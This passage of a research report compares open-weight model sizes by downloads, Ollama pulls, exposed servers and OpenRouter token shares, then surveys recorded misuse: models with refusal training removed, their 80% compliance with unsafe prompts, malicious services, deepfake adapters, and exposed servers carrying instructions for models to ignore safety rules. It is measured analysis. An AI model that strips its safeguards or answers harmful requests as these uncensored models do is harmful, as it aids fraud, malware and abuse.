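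The same study gives a little evidence about size. Its ten most downloaded models from that year include quantized copies of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with about 1% of downloads. Both use the format of MLC, a project for running models in web browsers and on phones. A website that runs a model in the browser has to send the model to each new visitor, which could explain why these small models are downloaded so often.

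Downloads of Qwen's GGUF files reached about 39.6 million a month in 2026, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and more than five times as many as Llama's. A Hugging Face post reproduced by traeai also ranks Qwen first and Gemma second in local inference, which means running models on one's own hardware. These figures group models by family, so they don't show which sizes people chose.

The download count on a developer's own Hugging Face page excludes nearly all of these downloads, as well as those through Ollama, which has its own library. By default, the command "ollama run llama3.1" downloads the files from Ollama's servers, so it adds nothing to Meta's count on Hugging Face.

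The size of this gap varies so widely between families that no single correction factor would work for every developer. Ollama's library page listed 114.1 million pulls (downloads) for Llama 3.1 on 9 May 2026, about two-thirds as many as the 8B and 70B chat versions had on Hugging Face two weeks later. Qwen3 had 28.5 million pulls, 9% of the Hugging Face total for its seven main models.

### How much memory each size needs

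The memory needed to run a model, in gigabytes, is approximately:

parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

An 8B model at exactly four bits per parameter needs 4 GB plus working memory, but files labelled "four-bit" are somewhat bigger. *Best Ollama Models (2026)*, a guide from Morph, which sells AI coding tools, lists download sizes of 5.2 GB for an 8B model, 19 GB for 30B, 43 GB for 70B and 404 GB for 671B. These work out at 4.8 to 5.2 bits per parameter. Most of the files use the Q4_K_M format, which stores scaling information for each block of parameters and keeps some of the more sensitive parameters at higher precision.

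The table uses Morph's sizes for the first two models and assumes 4.8 bits for the others:

| Model | At 16 bits | At exactly 4 bits | Typical "four-bit" file | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 5 GB | 8 GB graphics card |
| 30B | 60 GB | 15 GB | 19 GB | 24 GB graphics card or 32 GB Mac |
| 284B | 568 GB | 142 GB | about 170 GB | 256 GB Mac or three 80 GB data-center GPUs |
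| 2.8T | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | about 1,680 GB | four linked 512 GB Macs |

Most of the working memory goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the program doesn't have to recompute them. Llama 3.1 8B stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, usually at two bytes per number, or about 131,000 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens, Ollama's default limit according to Morph, needs about 0.5 GB. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, the cache takes up 17 GB, more than three times the size of the quantized model.

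Larger models also need a larger cache. Morph estimates that a 70B model needs 14 GB for 32,000 tokens. The same calculation for Llama's 70B model, which has 80 layers, gives about 11 GB, so Morph may be allowing for other temporary data. If a model barely fits on a graphics card, the card can run out of memory when someone gives the model a long document.

Ollama can put the part of a model that doesn't fit on the graphics card into ordinary memory, but the model then runs more slowly. Speed depends heavily on how fast the computer can read memory, because it has to read every active parameter for each new token. An Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card can read about 1,000 GB per second, so if a dense 32B model takes up 20 GB, the card can produce at most about 50 tokens per second for one user.

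A mixture-of-experts model can be much faster. Qwen3-Coder-30B uses 3.3B parameters per token, so the card reads only about 2 GB for each token, and the theoretical limit is nearly 500 tokens per second. The model's file still takes up 19 GB, so Morph is wrong to write that it has the memory footprint of a small model.

More aggressive quantization may let personal machines run larger models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt fits 74B parameters into 25 GB, or 2.7 bits each, so it can run on a 32 GB Mac. Prism ML's Bonsai 2 fits 27B into 8.3 GB. Such low precision usually reduces quality more than milder quantization does, although developers can limit the loss by training the model to work with it. If these methods keep improving, people could run larger models at home on the same hardware.

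### What Ollama's pull counts show

Ollama publishes one pull count per model family, which makes it hard to compare sizes. The 114.1 million pulls of Llama 3.1, for instance, cover the 8B, 70B and 405B versions together. But some families contain only small, only medium or only large models, so their counts can be added up by size.

On 9 May 2026, 46 families of generative language models had at least two million pulls each, and 18 of these kept to a single size band:

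| Band | Families | Pulls | Share | Most pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 10B) | 10 | 130M | 81% | Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), 68.5M |
| Medium (10B to 100B) | 7 | 27M | 17% | Phi-4 (14B), 7.5M |
| Large (over 100B) | 1 | 4M | 2% | DeepSeek-V3 (671B), 3.8M |

These 18 families had only a quarter of the pulls of all 46, so the shares are a rough guide. Without the Llama 3.2 family, the small models' share drops from 81% to 66%. Small models would still be well ahead, but part of their lead comes from the larger number of families with only small models.

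Pulls of the mixed families probably skew toward small models too, partly because of Ollama's defaults. A model's name can end in a tag that sets its size or quantization, and Ollama uses the tag "latest" if the user doesn't give one, according to documentation on Mintlify. In Ollama's list of example commands, "ollama run gemma3" gets the 4B model rather than the 12B or 27B one, and "ollama run deepseek-r1" gets a 7B model, one of DeepSeek's Qwen fine-tunes. Many of the 85 million pulls of DeepSeek-R1 must therefore be of models about a hundredth the size of the 671B one.

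Llama 3.2 may also have gained pulls because Ollama's introductory instructions use "ollama run llama3.2" as their first example, which many newcomers will have copied. Ollama's pull counts, like Hugging Face's download counts, don't measure later use, which may be entirely offline.

A larger model sometimes has more pulls than a smaller one from the same developer. Microsoft's Phi-4 (14B parameters) had 7.5 million pulls, while Phi-4-mini (3.8B) had 1.1 million. Microsoft released them within a few months of each other, so age explains little of the difference. Many users evidently have enough memory for a 14B model, which takes up about 9 GB, and see no reason to choose a weaker one.

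Cumulative totals also hide recent changes. Morph recorded Ollama's counts again on 16 October. Llama 3.1 had gained only about 6 million pulls since May, while Gemma 4, with sizes up to 31B, had gained nearly 20 million. The five Qwen families on both lists gained 43 million together, compared with roughly 24 million each for Gemma and Llama. Qwen leads in recent pulls, as it does in GGUF downloads, though Llama 3.1 still has the highest total.

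Some of the recent growth was in medium models. Qwen3.8-27B, which takes up 18 GB, had 4.1 million pulls about two months after its release. Llama 3.3, a 70B model that needs 43 GB, took well over a year to reach 3.8 million. Few people have a graphics card that can hold 43 GB, but 18 GB fits on a 24 GB card.

Pull counts for very large models can overstate local use because many of those pulls involve no local copy. Ollama lists 1.3 million pulls for a 744B model from Zhipu, but the model's only tag is labeled "cloud". When a user runs a cloud tag with the usual command, the model runs on Ollama's hosted GPUs. Ollama also offers both local and cloud versions of gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and its public totals don't separate the two kinds of pull.

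LM Studio does not appear to publish comparable counts. Downloads from the lmstudio-community account are the best public evidence of its use, but they omit models that LM Studio users get from other accounts.

### Servers left open to the internet

Internet scans can record which model sizes people have installed. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting makes it accept them from anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search with Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries. Anyone can request a list of the models on an exposed server, with their parameter counts and quantization, so researchers can record these details without running the models.

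Models of 8B to 14B were the most common, on 26% of machines, with 1–3B and 4–7B close behind. SentinelLABS calls this a cluster in the "mid-range", but the result depends on how the sizes are grouped. If few machines have models from both of the smaller ranges, more machines have a model of 1B to 7B than one of 8B to 14B. The 8–14B range also includes the very popular 8B versions of Llama and Qwen, which count as small models in this report. The scan is good evidence that people install models up to about 14B, but not that they prefer medium models to small ones.

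Q4_K_M, a four-bit quantization format, appeared on 48% of machines. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations the researchers recorded, compared with 19% for 16-bit. Q4_K_M was the most common format on university networks, large clouds, small hosting companies and home connections. This suggests that people with very different hardware choose the same compromise between memory and quality, or accept the default.

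Many of the machines were not personal computers. SentinelLABS grouped them by broad type of infrastructure and found 32% on the largest cloud platforms and 32% on telecom or home networks. Using a finer classification of networks, it found 56% on fixed telecom connections, which include home internet. It couldn't determine the type for 16% to 19% of machines, depending on the method.

The count also gives the same weight to a machine that appeared once and one that was always online. The 36% of machines that appeared only once made up less than 1% of the 7.23 million observations. Nearly 76% came from the 13% of machines that appeared more than 100 times. Some of the brief appearances could be repeat sightings of the same computers, because home internet providers often change their customers' IP addresses.

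An installed model may also sit unused. Machines on home networks stored more models on average than other machines but were less likely to be running one when the researchers checked. Cheap rented servers were more likely to be running a model. A small group of about 5,000 capable machines was online 87% of the time and had an average of 1.8 models running. SentinelLABS doesn't give the sizes of the running models, which would be better evidence of use than the sizes of the installed ones.

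AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* describes a smaller scan that found similar models, including a 3B Llama and a 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 on a sample of European servers. These are examples, so they don't show how common each size was. The total of 25,000 servers is far below SentinelLABS's 175,108, but close to the 23,000 machines SentinelLABS describes as a persistent core. A shorter scan would miss most machines that are online only briefly.

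Exposed servers matter for safety because strangers can use them at the owner's expense. Nearly half of the machines in the SentinelLABS scan offered tool calling, which lets a model send instructions to other software, and at least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS also warns that a flaw in a common model and format could affect many of these machines at once. This is plausible because so many use the Q4_K_M format, though SentinelLABS doesn't report such a flaw.

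The scans miss everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, as well as people who use LM Studio or llama.cpp. The owners of exposed servers may have better hardware than most laptop users, which would make the scans overstate the larger sizes. But many cheap rented servers have no graphics card and can run only tiny models at a reasonable speed, so it is hard to tell whether the scans overstate or understate the larger sizes overall.

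### Very large models at home

llama.cpp can now run GGUF versions of models with up to about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The AI Wire. No ordinary personal computer has the 1,680 GB of memory that a typical four-bit version would need, but several machines can share the work. If four Macs each hold a quarter of the model's layers, the first processes a token through its own layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. The result is only a small list of numbers, so the connection doesn't have to carry the model's parameters for each token.

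Few people are likely to run a model on four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. Apple launched the machine in 2025, and that version cost about $9,500, so four would have cost about $38,000. A single expensive personal computer can run models at the lower end of the large band. For example, Morph lists a 125B Qwen model that takes up 105 GB and is meant for Macs with 128 GB.

Download counts could exaggerate how often people run the biggest models locally. Uploaders usually split very large GGUF models into many files, and Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately. One complete download of a 1,680 GB model split into 50 GB files would add 34 to the public counter, while one download of an 8B model stored in a single file would add one.

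## Which model sizes do most work on hosted services

On OpenRouter, the main public source of figures on hosted use, large models process most of the text handled by open models. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that small models dominate. The pattern is nearly the opposite for language-model downloads, where models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the total and models over 100 billion account for about 8%.

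### How OpenRouter counts tokens

When a request is passed to a company that hosts the chosen model, OpenRouter records the time, the model, the host and the number of tokens in the request and the answer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about two years of these records. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not have access to the text of the requests.

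OpenRouter counts tokens, so its total goes up each time someone uses a model, and goes up more for longer texts. If a host downloads a model once and uses it to answer a million requests of 5,000 tokens each, Hugging Face counts one download and OpenRouter counts five billion tokens.

Some hosted use involves no download. The most used model on OpenRouter in November 2026 was an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* lists the host as DeepSeek, which doesn't need to download its own model.

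Repetition also inflates token counts. A coding agent typically resends the earlier conversation at every step. If it starts with 20,000 tokens of code and takes 30 steps, that code alone adds 600,000 tokens to the count. Wordy models also have higher counts. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* reports that this model wrote 210 million tokens to complete a set of tests, while the median comparable model needed 140 million.

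OpenRouter warns in *LLM Rankings* that its token totals do not measure requests, users or spending. The rankings also leave out requests that customers keep private, and they list free and paid versions of a model separately.

### From DeepSeek's dominance to a wider field

Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures from OpenRouter for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have 671B parameters each, had up to 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025 and still had 31.1% in January 2026. Xiaomi's 309B MiMo-V2-Flash had another 27.2% that January, so models over 100B had at least 58% of the tokens that month.

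The restriction to ten models a month probably favors large ones. A family whose use is spread over many models can have a lot of traffic without any one of them making the list. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but the zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models' traffic was fragmented and that none of these models stayed in the lead for long, so small models are especially likely to be missing. If the percentages are shares of the top ten's tokens, as seems likely, they overstate the large models' share of all open-model use.

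*State of AI* isn't limited to the top ten, but its size limits differ from the ones used here:

| | *State of AI* | This report |
|---|---|---|
| Small | under 15B | under 10B |
| Medium | 15B to 70B | 10B to 100B |
| Large | 70B or more | over 100B |

The study classes Google's 12B Gemma 3 as small and Llama 3.3 70B as large, while this report classes both as medium. The study seems to measure size by total parameters, since it classes gpt-oss-20b as medium even though only about 4B of its parameters are active.

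In the study's weekly data, small models' share of open-model tokens fell over the year to November 2025, while the shares of medium and large models rose. Developers kept releasing small models, so a lack of choice doesn't explain the decline. Medium models had almost no traffic until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in November 2024, and Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-20b later brought more. Use of large models spread from DeepSeek to others, including Qwen3-235B-A22B and gpt-oss-120b. By late 2025, no single open model had more than a quarter of open-model tokens.

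### The rankings in late 2026

That spread didn't last. In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, the October version of V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, according to 第一财经 (Yicai) in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (2026). This was nearly 40% of the service's total of 252 trillion, which includes closed models, and more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. A year earlier, the whole service had processed 6.18 trillion tokens in a week.

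The table shows some of the most used open models whose sizes are public. The November figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the September ones from OpenRouter:

| Model | Total parameters | Week ending | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 552B | 22 November | 65T |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, original version | 552B | 22 November | 15.4T |
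| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 22 November | 12.2T |
| Tencent Hy4 preview | 770B | 6 September | 14.7T |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra, free version | 550B | 6 September | 3.6T |

The first three models alone accounted for 44% of all tokens on OpenRouter in the week measured. All the open models in the September top ten appear to have had at least 100B parameters.

The word "Flash" usually marks a cheaper, faster model, and DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest in its new family. Even so, it has 55 times as many parameters as this report's upper limit for a small model. Hosted traffic therefore tends to go to large models, but not necessarily to flagships. DeepSeek's customers had little choice, though, because the company had not yet launched V4.1-Pro when it released V4.1-Flash in September, and it soon began sending requests for its older flagship, V4-Pro, to V4.1-Flash.

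Large models' lead would be much smaller if the table measured size by active parameters. V4.1-Flash uses 8B parameters for each token it reads and 16B for each token it writes. The average request on OpenRouter in late 2025 had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. With that mix, V4.1-Flash would use 8B parameters for about 94% of its tokens, so its computation per token would be close to that of a small model.

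### Why hosting favors large models

Hosting removes the main obstacle to running a large model, which is memory. At four bits per parameter, V4.1-Flash would need about 276 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. A host can load the model once and answer many customers at the same time, so each customer pays for only a small part of the hardware.

Artificial Analysis lists the October version at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A request with 5,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens would cost about a fifth of a cent. Someone who makes a few hundred requests a day would save very little by switching to a weaker model, although a company that makes millions of requests a day might save a lot.

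Free offers also raise the totals of some large models. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* reports that MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell about 55%, from 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week to 6.23 trillion in the next. Two of the ten most used models in early September were free versions, including Nvidia's 550B model. But free offers can't explain most of the gap between large and small models, because the October version of V4.1 Flash would still rank first after a 55% cut.

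### How representative OpenRouter is

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use. They argue that its users and selection of models are limited, and that its figures are skewed toward models that lack a hosted service elsewhere. The last point doesn't fit the current leader, V4.1-Flash, because DeepSeek sells access to it directly.

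OpenRouter's users may not be typical of everyone who runs open models. More than half of open-model tokens on the service went to roleplay in mid-2025, and another 15% to 20% went to programming. A hospital that sorts letters or a phone app that translates signs may need a very different model.

OpenRouter's data also leaves out people who run models on their own hardware, which is easiest to do with small models. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes this objection to *State of AI* and suggests that small models are widely used on personal devices for tasks such as translation and summarization. Mozilla.ai offers a tool for tracking such use, but the post gives no usage figures. Aubakirova and colleagues accept the objection and write that total use of small models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

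Other hosted services process far more tokens than OpenRouter, at least for some models. DeepSeek V4 Flash led OpenRouter with 7.22 trillion tokens in the week to 2 August 2026, but the coding tool OpenCode reported 8 trillion for the same model in a single day, 5 trillion of them free, according to IT之家's *OpenRouter称上周DeepSeek-V4-Flash调用量位居榜首* (2026). This supports the finding that hosted users favor large models, though OpenCode's users are programmers too.

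Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day with models its customers have customized. OpenRouter was then handling about 28 trillion a day for all models, open and closed. If many of Fireworks' customers fine-tune 8B models to save money on routine tasks, small models could have a far larger share of hosted use than OpenRouter's figures suggest, but if they mostly adapt large models, those figures may be about right. Lambert calls all current measures of open-model adoption very imprecise.

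Open models are also popular on a second routing service, Vercel's AI Gateway, where they processed 56% of the tokens in August 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). But this figure doesn't show what sizes those models were.

### Where downloads and tokens disagree

Lambert and Brand are more positive about OpenRouter than Longpre and colleagues. They find that all the available usage data correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads and have a similar distribution. This holds reasonably well for regions, but it fails for model size:

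| | Hugging Face downloads | OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share | 56% of the total by March 2026 | 72.7% in January 2026 |
| Qwen compared with DeepSeek | More than 5 times as many by January 2026 | 0.4 times as many in the year to November 2025 |
| Share of DeepSeek V3 and R1 | About 2% of the top-ten lists in May 2026 | 31.1% in January 2026 |

Download and token figures can agree on region but disagree on model size because China has leaders by both measures. Qwen gets most of its downloads from small models, and DeepSeek gets most of its tokens from large ones. Both raise the Chinese share, so a comparison by region hides the difference in size.

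The dates in the table don't match exactly, but that can't explain the gap between 2% and 31%. The developers' reputations might explain part of it, since people may choose DeepSeek for reasons other than size. A better test would compare Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 235B on both measures. OpenRouter records the model for every request, so it could make this comparison for the sizes it offers.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many tokens a model processes on hosted services, even among large models. Interconnects lists 119 times as many downloads for GLM-5.3-Flash as for Tencent's Hy4 preview, though the two have similar traffic.

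### One download against 10,000 laptops

Suppose 10,000 people each download an 8B model and make 20 requests a day on a laptop. If each request has 5,400 tokens of input and output combined, the average on OpenRouter in late 2025, each laptop processes 108,000 tokens a day, and all 10,000 process 1.08 billion. These assumptions are generous, since many people who download a model soon stop using it.

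Now suppose a hosting company downloads the 320B GLM-5.3-Flash once and copies it to its own servers. It has 1,000 customers, each a programmer with a coding agent that makes 100 requests a day. Each request is 20,000 tokens, a typical length for programming according to *State of AI*. The company then processes two billion tokens a day, almost twice as many as the 10,000 laptops, but Hugging Face counts 10,000 downloads of the small model and one of the large model.

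The company needs only 540 customers to match the laptops, mainly because of the agents. If its customers used the model as lightly as the laptop owners do, it would need 10,000. Either number is realistic for a hosting company, because two billion tokens a day is about 0.1% of what GLM-5.3-Flash was processing on OpenRouter in early September.

Laptops seem unlikely to make up for small models' low share of hosted use. By a rough estimate using the same assumptions, it would take about 132 million laptops to match the 100 trillion tokens that one DeepSeek model processed on OpenRouter in a week. The 46 most popular language-model families on Ollama had roughly 640 million pulls by May 2026, so about one pull in five would have to correspond to a laptop in daily use. That seems unlikely because many pulls are repeats, updates or brief trials. OpenRouter also handles only part of all hosted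 use, so matching the total would take even more laptops.

Small models on company servers are much harder to rule out. A company can download an 8B model once and use it to label ten million documents a day. Hugging Face would count this as one download, and none of the use would appear in OpenRouter's data. At 1,000 tokens per document, the work would come to ten billion tokens a day, five times the total for the hosting company in the example.

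## Recorded misuse by model size

Most published language models altered to stop refusing harmful requests are small. But the websites and attack tools that researchers have traced to a particular model often use medium-sized ones, with 13B to 70B parameters. Most of the deepfake image generators that researchers have counted are adapters for base models of roughly 1B to 12B. For the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, the main evidence comes from laboratory tests of a large model rather than recorded cases.

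### Language models with refusals removed

Developers usually train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or fraud scripts. Once the weights are public, other people can undo this training, and many upload the result as an "uncensored" model. Three studies have counted these models on Hugging Face. Their totals differ partly because they use different definitions of "uncensored".

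Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "unrestricted". The search found 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads in total as of 9 September 2025. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, alone had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The uncensored models' total equals about 1% of the 3.5 billion downloads of text decoders in the October 2025 study of Hugging Face's 50 most downloaded publishers. The 43.1 million figure may be too high, because the search terms included "roleplay" and some role-play models still refuse harmful requests.

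Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead trained software to identify uncensored models by their links to models and datasets already known to be uncensored. The software labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That is four times Sokhansanj's figure, mainly because the list includes popular models that never had safeguards to remove. The original Mistral-7B alone had 20 million downloads, and the top ten models had nearly half of the total. Few people would count r1-1776, one of the most liked models on the list, as misuse, because the American company Perplexity made it by retraining the 671B DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on topics that China censors.

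10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most recent count, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and includes 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies of them and 547 merges. A language model sorted the search results and discarded 30% as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions against human judgments, so the error rate is unknown.

According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until a free tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made with one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. More models do not necessarily mean more use. New applications built on uncensored models were already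 multiplying on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2025, before the tool appeared. 10a Labs links that growth to Ollama, which made the models easier to install.

Both studies that report model sizes find them concentrated at or just below 8B. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries are between 3B and 8B. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common size is 8.1B, with about 1,750 models, or a fifth of the total, and smaller peaks occur near 3B and 13B.

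Ordinary derivatives probably have a similar size distribution, since partial counts of them are also concentrated at 7B and 8B. If so, people who remove refusals choose these sizes for the same reasons as other people who modify models, such as the limits of consumer graphics cards, and the concentration isn't evidence that small models are especially attractive for misuse.

The base families differ more. Llama and Qwen each account for about 30% of the uncensored entries, or roughly 3,700 each, calculated from 10a Labs' percentages. Hugging Face's August 2026 totals imply about 32,000 Llama derivatives of all kinds and 151,000 Qwen derivatives. Uncensored versions would then make up about 11% of Llama derivatives but only 2.5% of Qwen derivatives. The true gap may be smaller, because many old Llama derivatives may lack the tag Hugging Face uses to count them. Chinese base models accounted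 for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and have accounted for about half since the spring of 2025.

### Willing to answer, but how well?

Smaller uncensored models seem to comply with harmful requests about as often as larger ones. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made no systematic difference, and some 14B models complied at least as often as 70B ones. One unmodified model, DeepSeek's 14B fine-tune of Qwen, complied with 39%.

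The test recorded whether the model answered the request, not whether its malware would run or its fraud scheme would fool anyone, so a useless answer still counted as compliance. This matters when comparing models by size, because size mostly affects how good the answers are.

A model too small to plan a complicated cyberattack can still produce abuse, which doesn't require much reasoning. Lin and colleagues tested a chatbot that someone had made by fine-tuning a 410-million-parameter model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, and two larger models used as judges rated its answers as highly harmful.

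Quality did matter in *Malla* (2024), an earlier study that identified eight models behind malicious services, including the open Pygmalion-13B and two closed OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. The two closed models were better at creating malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites than Pygmalion-13B and an uncensored Llama 2. The models also differ in developer and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

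### Models behind websites and attack tools

Researchers often cannot tell which model a malicious service uses. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation. Using settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, they identified the underlying models for 65 of the sites, about a third. Of these, 52 used at least one open uncensored model. Most offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

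The most common uncensored model on these sites was a 13B derivative of Llama 2, which 18 of them used. A 70B model came second, with ten sites, and a derivative of Mistral's Mixtral, which has about 47B parameters in total, came third with six. All three are medium models. The table adds the other named cases whose size is known:

| Use | Size | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot imitating Hitler | 410M | Small |
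| WormGPT, a hacking chatbot sold on underground forums | 6B (the sellers' claim) | Small |
| Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service | 7B and 8B | Small |
| 18 websites, mainly for role-play and storytelling | 13B | Medium |
| Two attack tools from one GitHub account | about 47B | Medium |
| Ten websites | 70B | Medium |

The attack tools come from 10a Labs' data and the other cases from Lin and colleagues. The list is too short and uneven to yield percentages, but its mix of sizes differs from that of published uncensored models, where sizes up to 8B are the most common. One likely reason is that a website's owner can spread the cost of a larger model over many customers, as other hosting companies do. Muah.AI had more than 14,000 active users, and its more expensive subscriptions gave access to larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

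Suitability may matter more than size. Lin and colleagues report that the purpose the model's maker advertised matched the service the website offered in 85% of cases. The popular 13B model, for instance, was made for role-play and storytelling. It was also about two years old when they collected their data, and many newer and stronger models of the same size existed by then.

Mainstream hosting services seldom offer uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. Most users of very large open models rely on hosting, so their scarcity there probably limits misuse of the largest uncensored models more than misuse of an 8B model that runs on a laptop. But some specialised hosts do offer uncensored models. Venice.ai commissioned a 24B one from a well-known maker of such models and sells access to it. Other people have since published 73 repackaged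 copies of that model on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or Venice's service.

Two studies searched GitHub for projects that use uncensored models and reached very different conclusions. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. Lin and colleagues found 229 and judged only 14 (6%) to be built for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. They described most of the rest as benign. In their study, two security professionals reviewed every project by hand, whereas 10a Labs classified projects automatically. 10a Labs also searched more widely, in a later study, and may have found a different mix of projects. The 25% figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

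Researchers have found fewer cases on criminal forums. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three forums. Twenty advertised applications, and most of the others explained how to build one. Sellers' claims about the underlying model may also be false, since sellers have good reason to hide a cheap model or invent one that sounds impressive.

### Image generators and small adapters

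The largest counts of models made for a harmful purpose are of image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models customised to depict a particular real person. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. These were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models it examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and it found no sign that the subjects had consented.

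At least 80% of the Celebrity models were LoRA adapters. An adapter's size determines how easily people can copy and share it, but they can't produce an image without its base model, whose size determines what hardware they need.

The researchers compared two families of base models. Stable Diffusion is the older one. Its popular version 1.5 has about 1B parameters, and the later SDXL has about 3.5B. Flux, released in August 2024, has about 12B. These are the results for variants that had at least a modest number of downloads:

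| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Deepfake models | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of deepfake models on Civitai | 759,000 | 722,000 |

Flux almost matched Stable Diffusion's deepfake downloads within about five months of its release, although Stable Diffusion had been available for much longer. By December 2024, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai were for deepfakes. Uploads of Celebrity models also jumped in the month Flux came out. The smallest available base model did not attract the most new deepfake adapters. Flux's larger size may have contributed by improving image quality, but Flux also had a newer design that suited adapters.

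Even the larger base model is just above the line between small and medium, and it runs on consumer hardware. A policy that covered only models over 100B would miss all of this misuse. A study limited to Hugging Face would miss most of the deepfake models, because about nine in ten of those in the comparison were on Civitai.

Custom models are also shared on the dark web. In December 2025, analysts from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, examined a forum there that offered 202 of them. Some could reproduce the likenesses of known victims. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that adapters are hard to suppress because the files are small and work offline, and because their makers can remove information that would help investigators trace them.

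The same document counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes a large expansion in open video models during 2025, but says the totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports.

The total rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If both years' totals include videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have spent more of their time on it. IWF counted images and videos rather than models, so its figures can't show how much of the material came from models of each size.

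### Misuse on private machines

When someone runs a model on a private computer, neither the developer nor a hosting company can see the requests. This hides misuse of small models in particular, because they are the easiest to run at home. Customers have to be able to find a website that advertises a 70B model, so researchers can find it too. This difference in visibility may partly explain why medium models are prominent among the traced services.

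Some misuse of large models also goes unrecorded. A government or a well-funded criminal group could remove a flagship model's refusals on its own servers and never publish the result. Upload counts would not include that modified model, just as they don't include companies' private fine-tunes.

Evidence about private use is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum wanted help using AI for scam calls. Neither account gives a model size. Some private use is legitimate, such as security research or police simulations of possible attacks.

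SentinelLABS found instructions to ignore safety rules on 201 exposed Ollama servers, about one in 900. This is a lower bound, because the scan could detect only instructions visible to outsiders. A server with an uncensored model would not need such instructions.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days between June and September 2026. Outsiders asked the servers to download uncensored models 501 times. The requests named eight models, including a 12B version of Google's Gemma. The people who sent them may have wanted to run uncensored models at someone else's expense.

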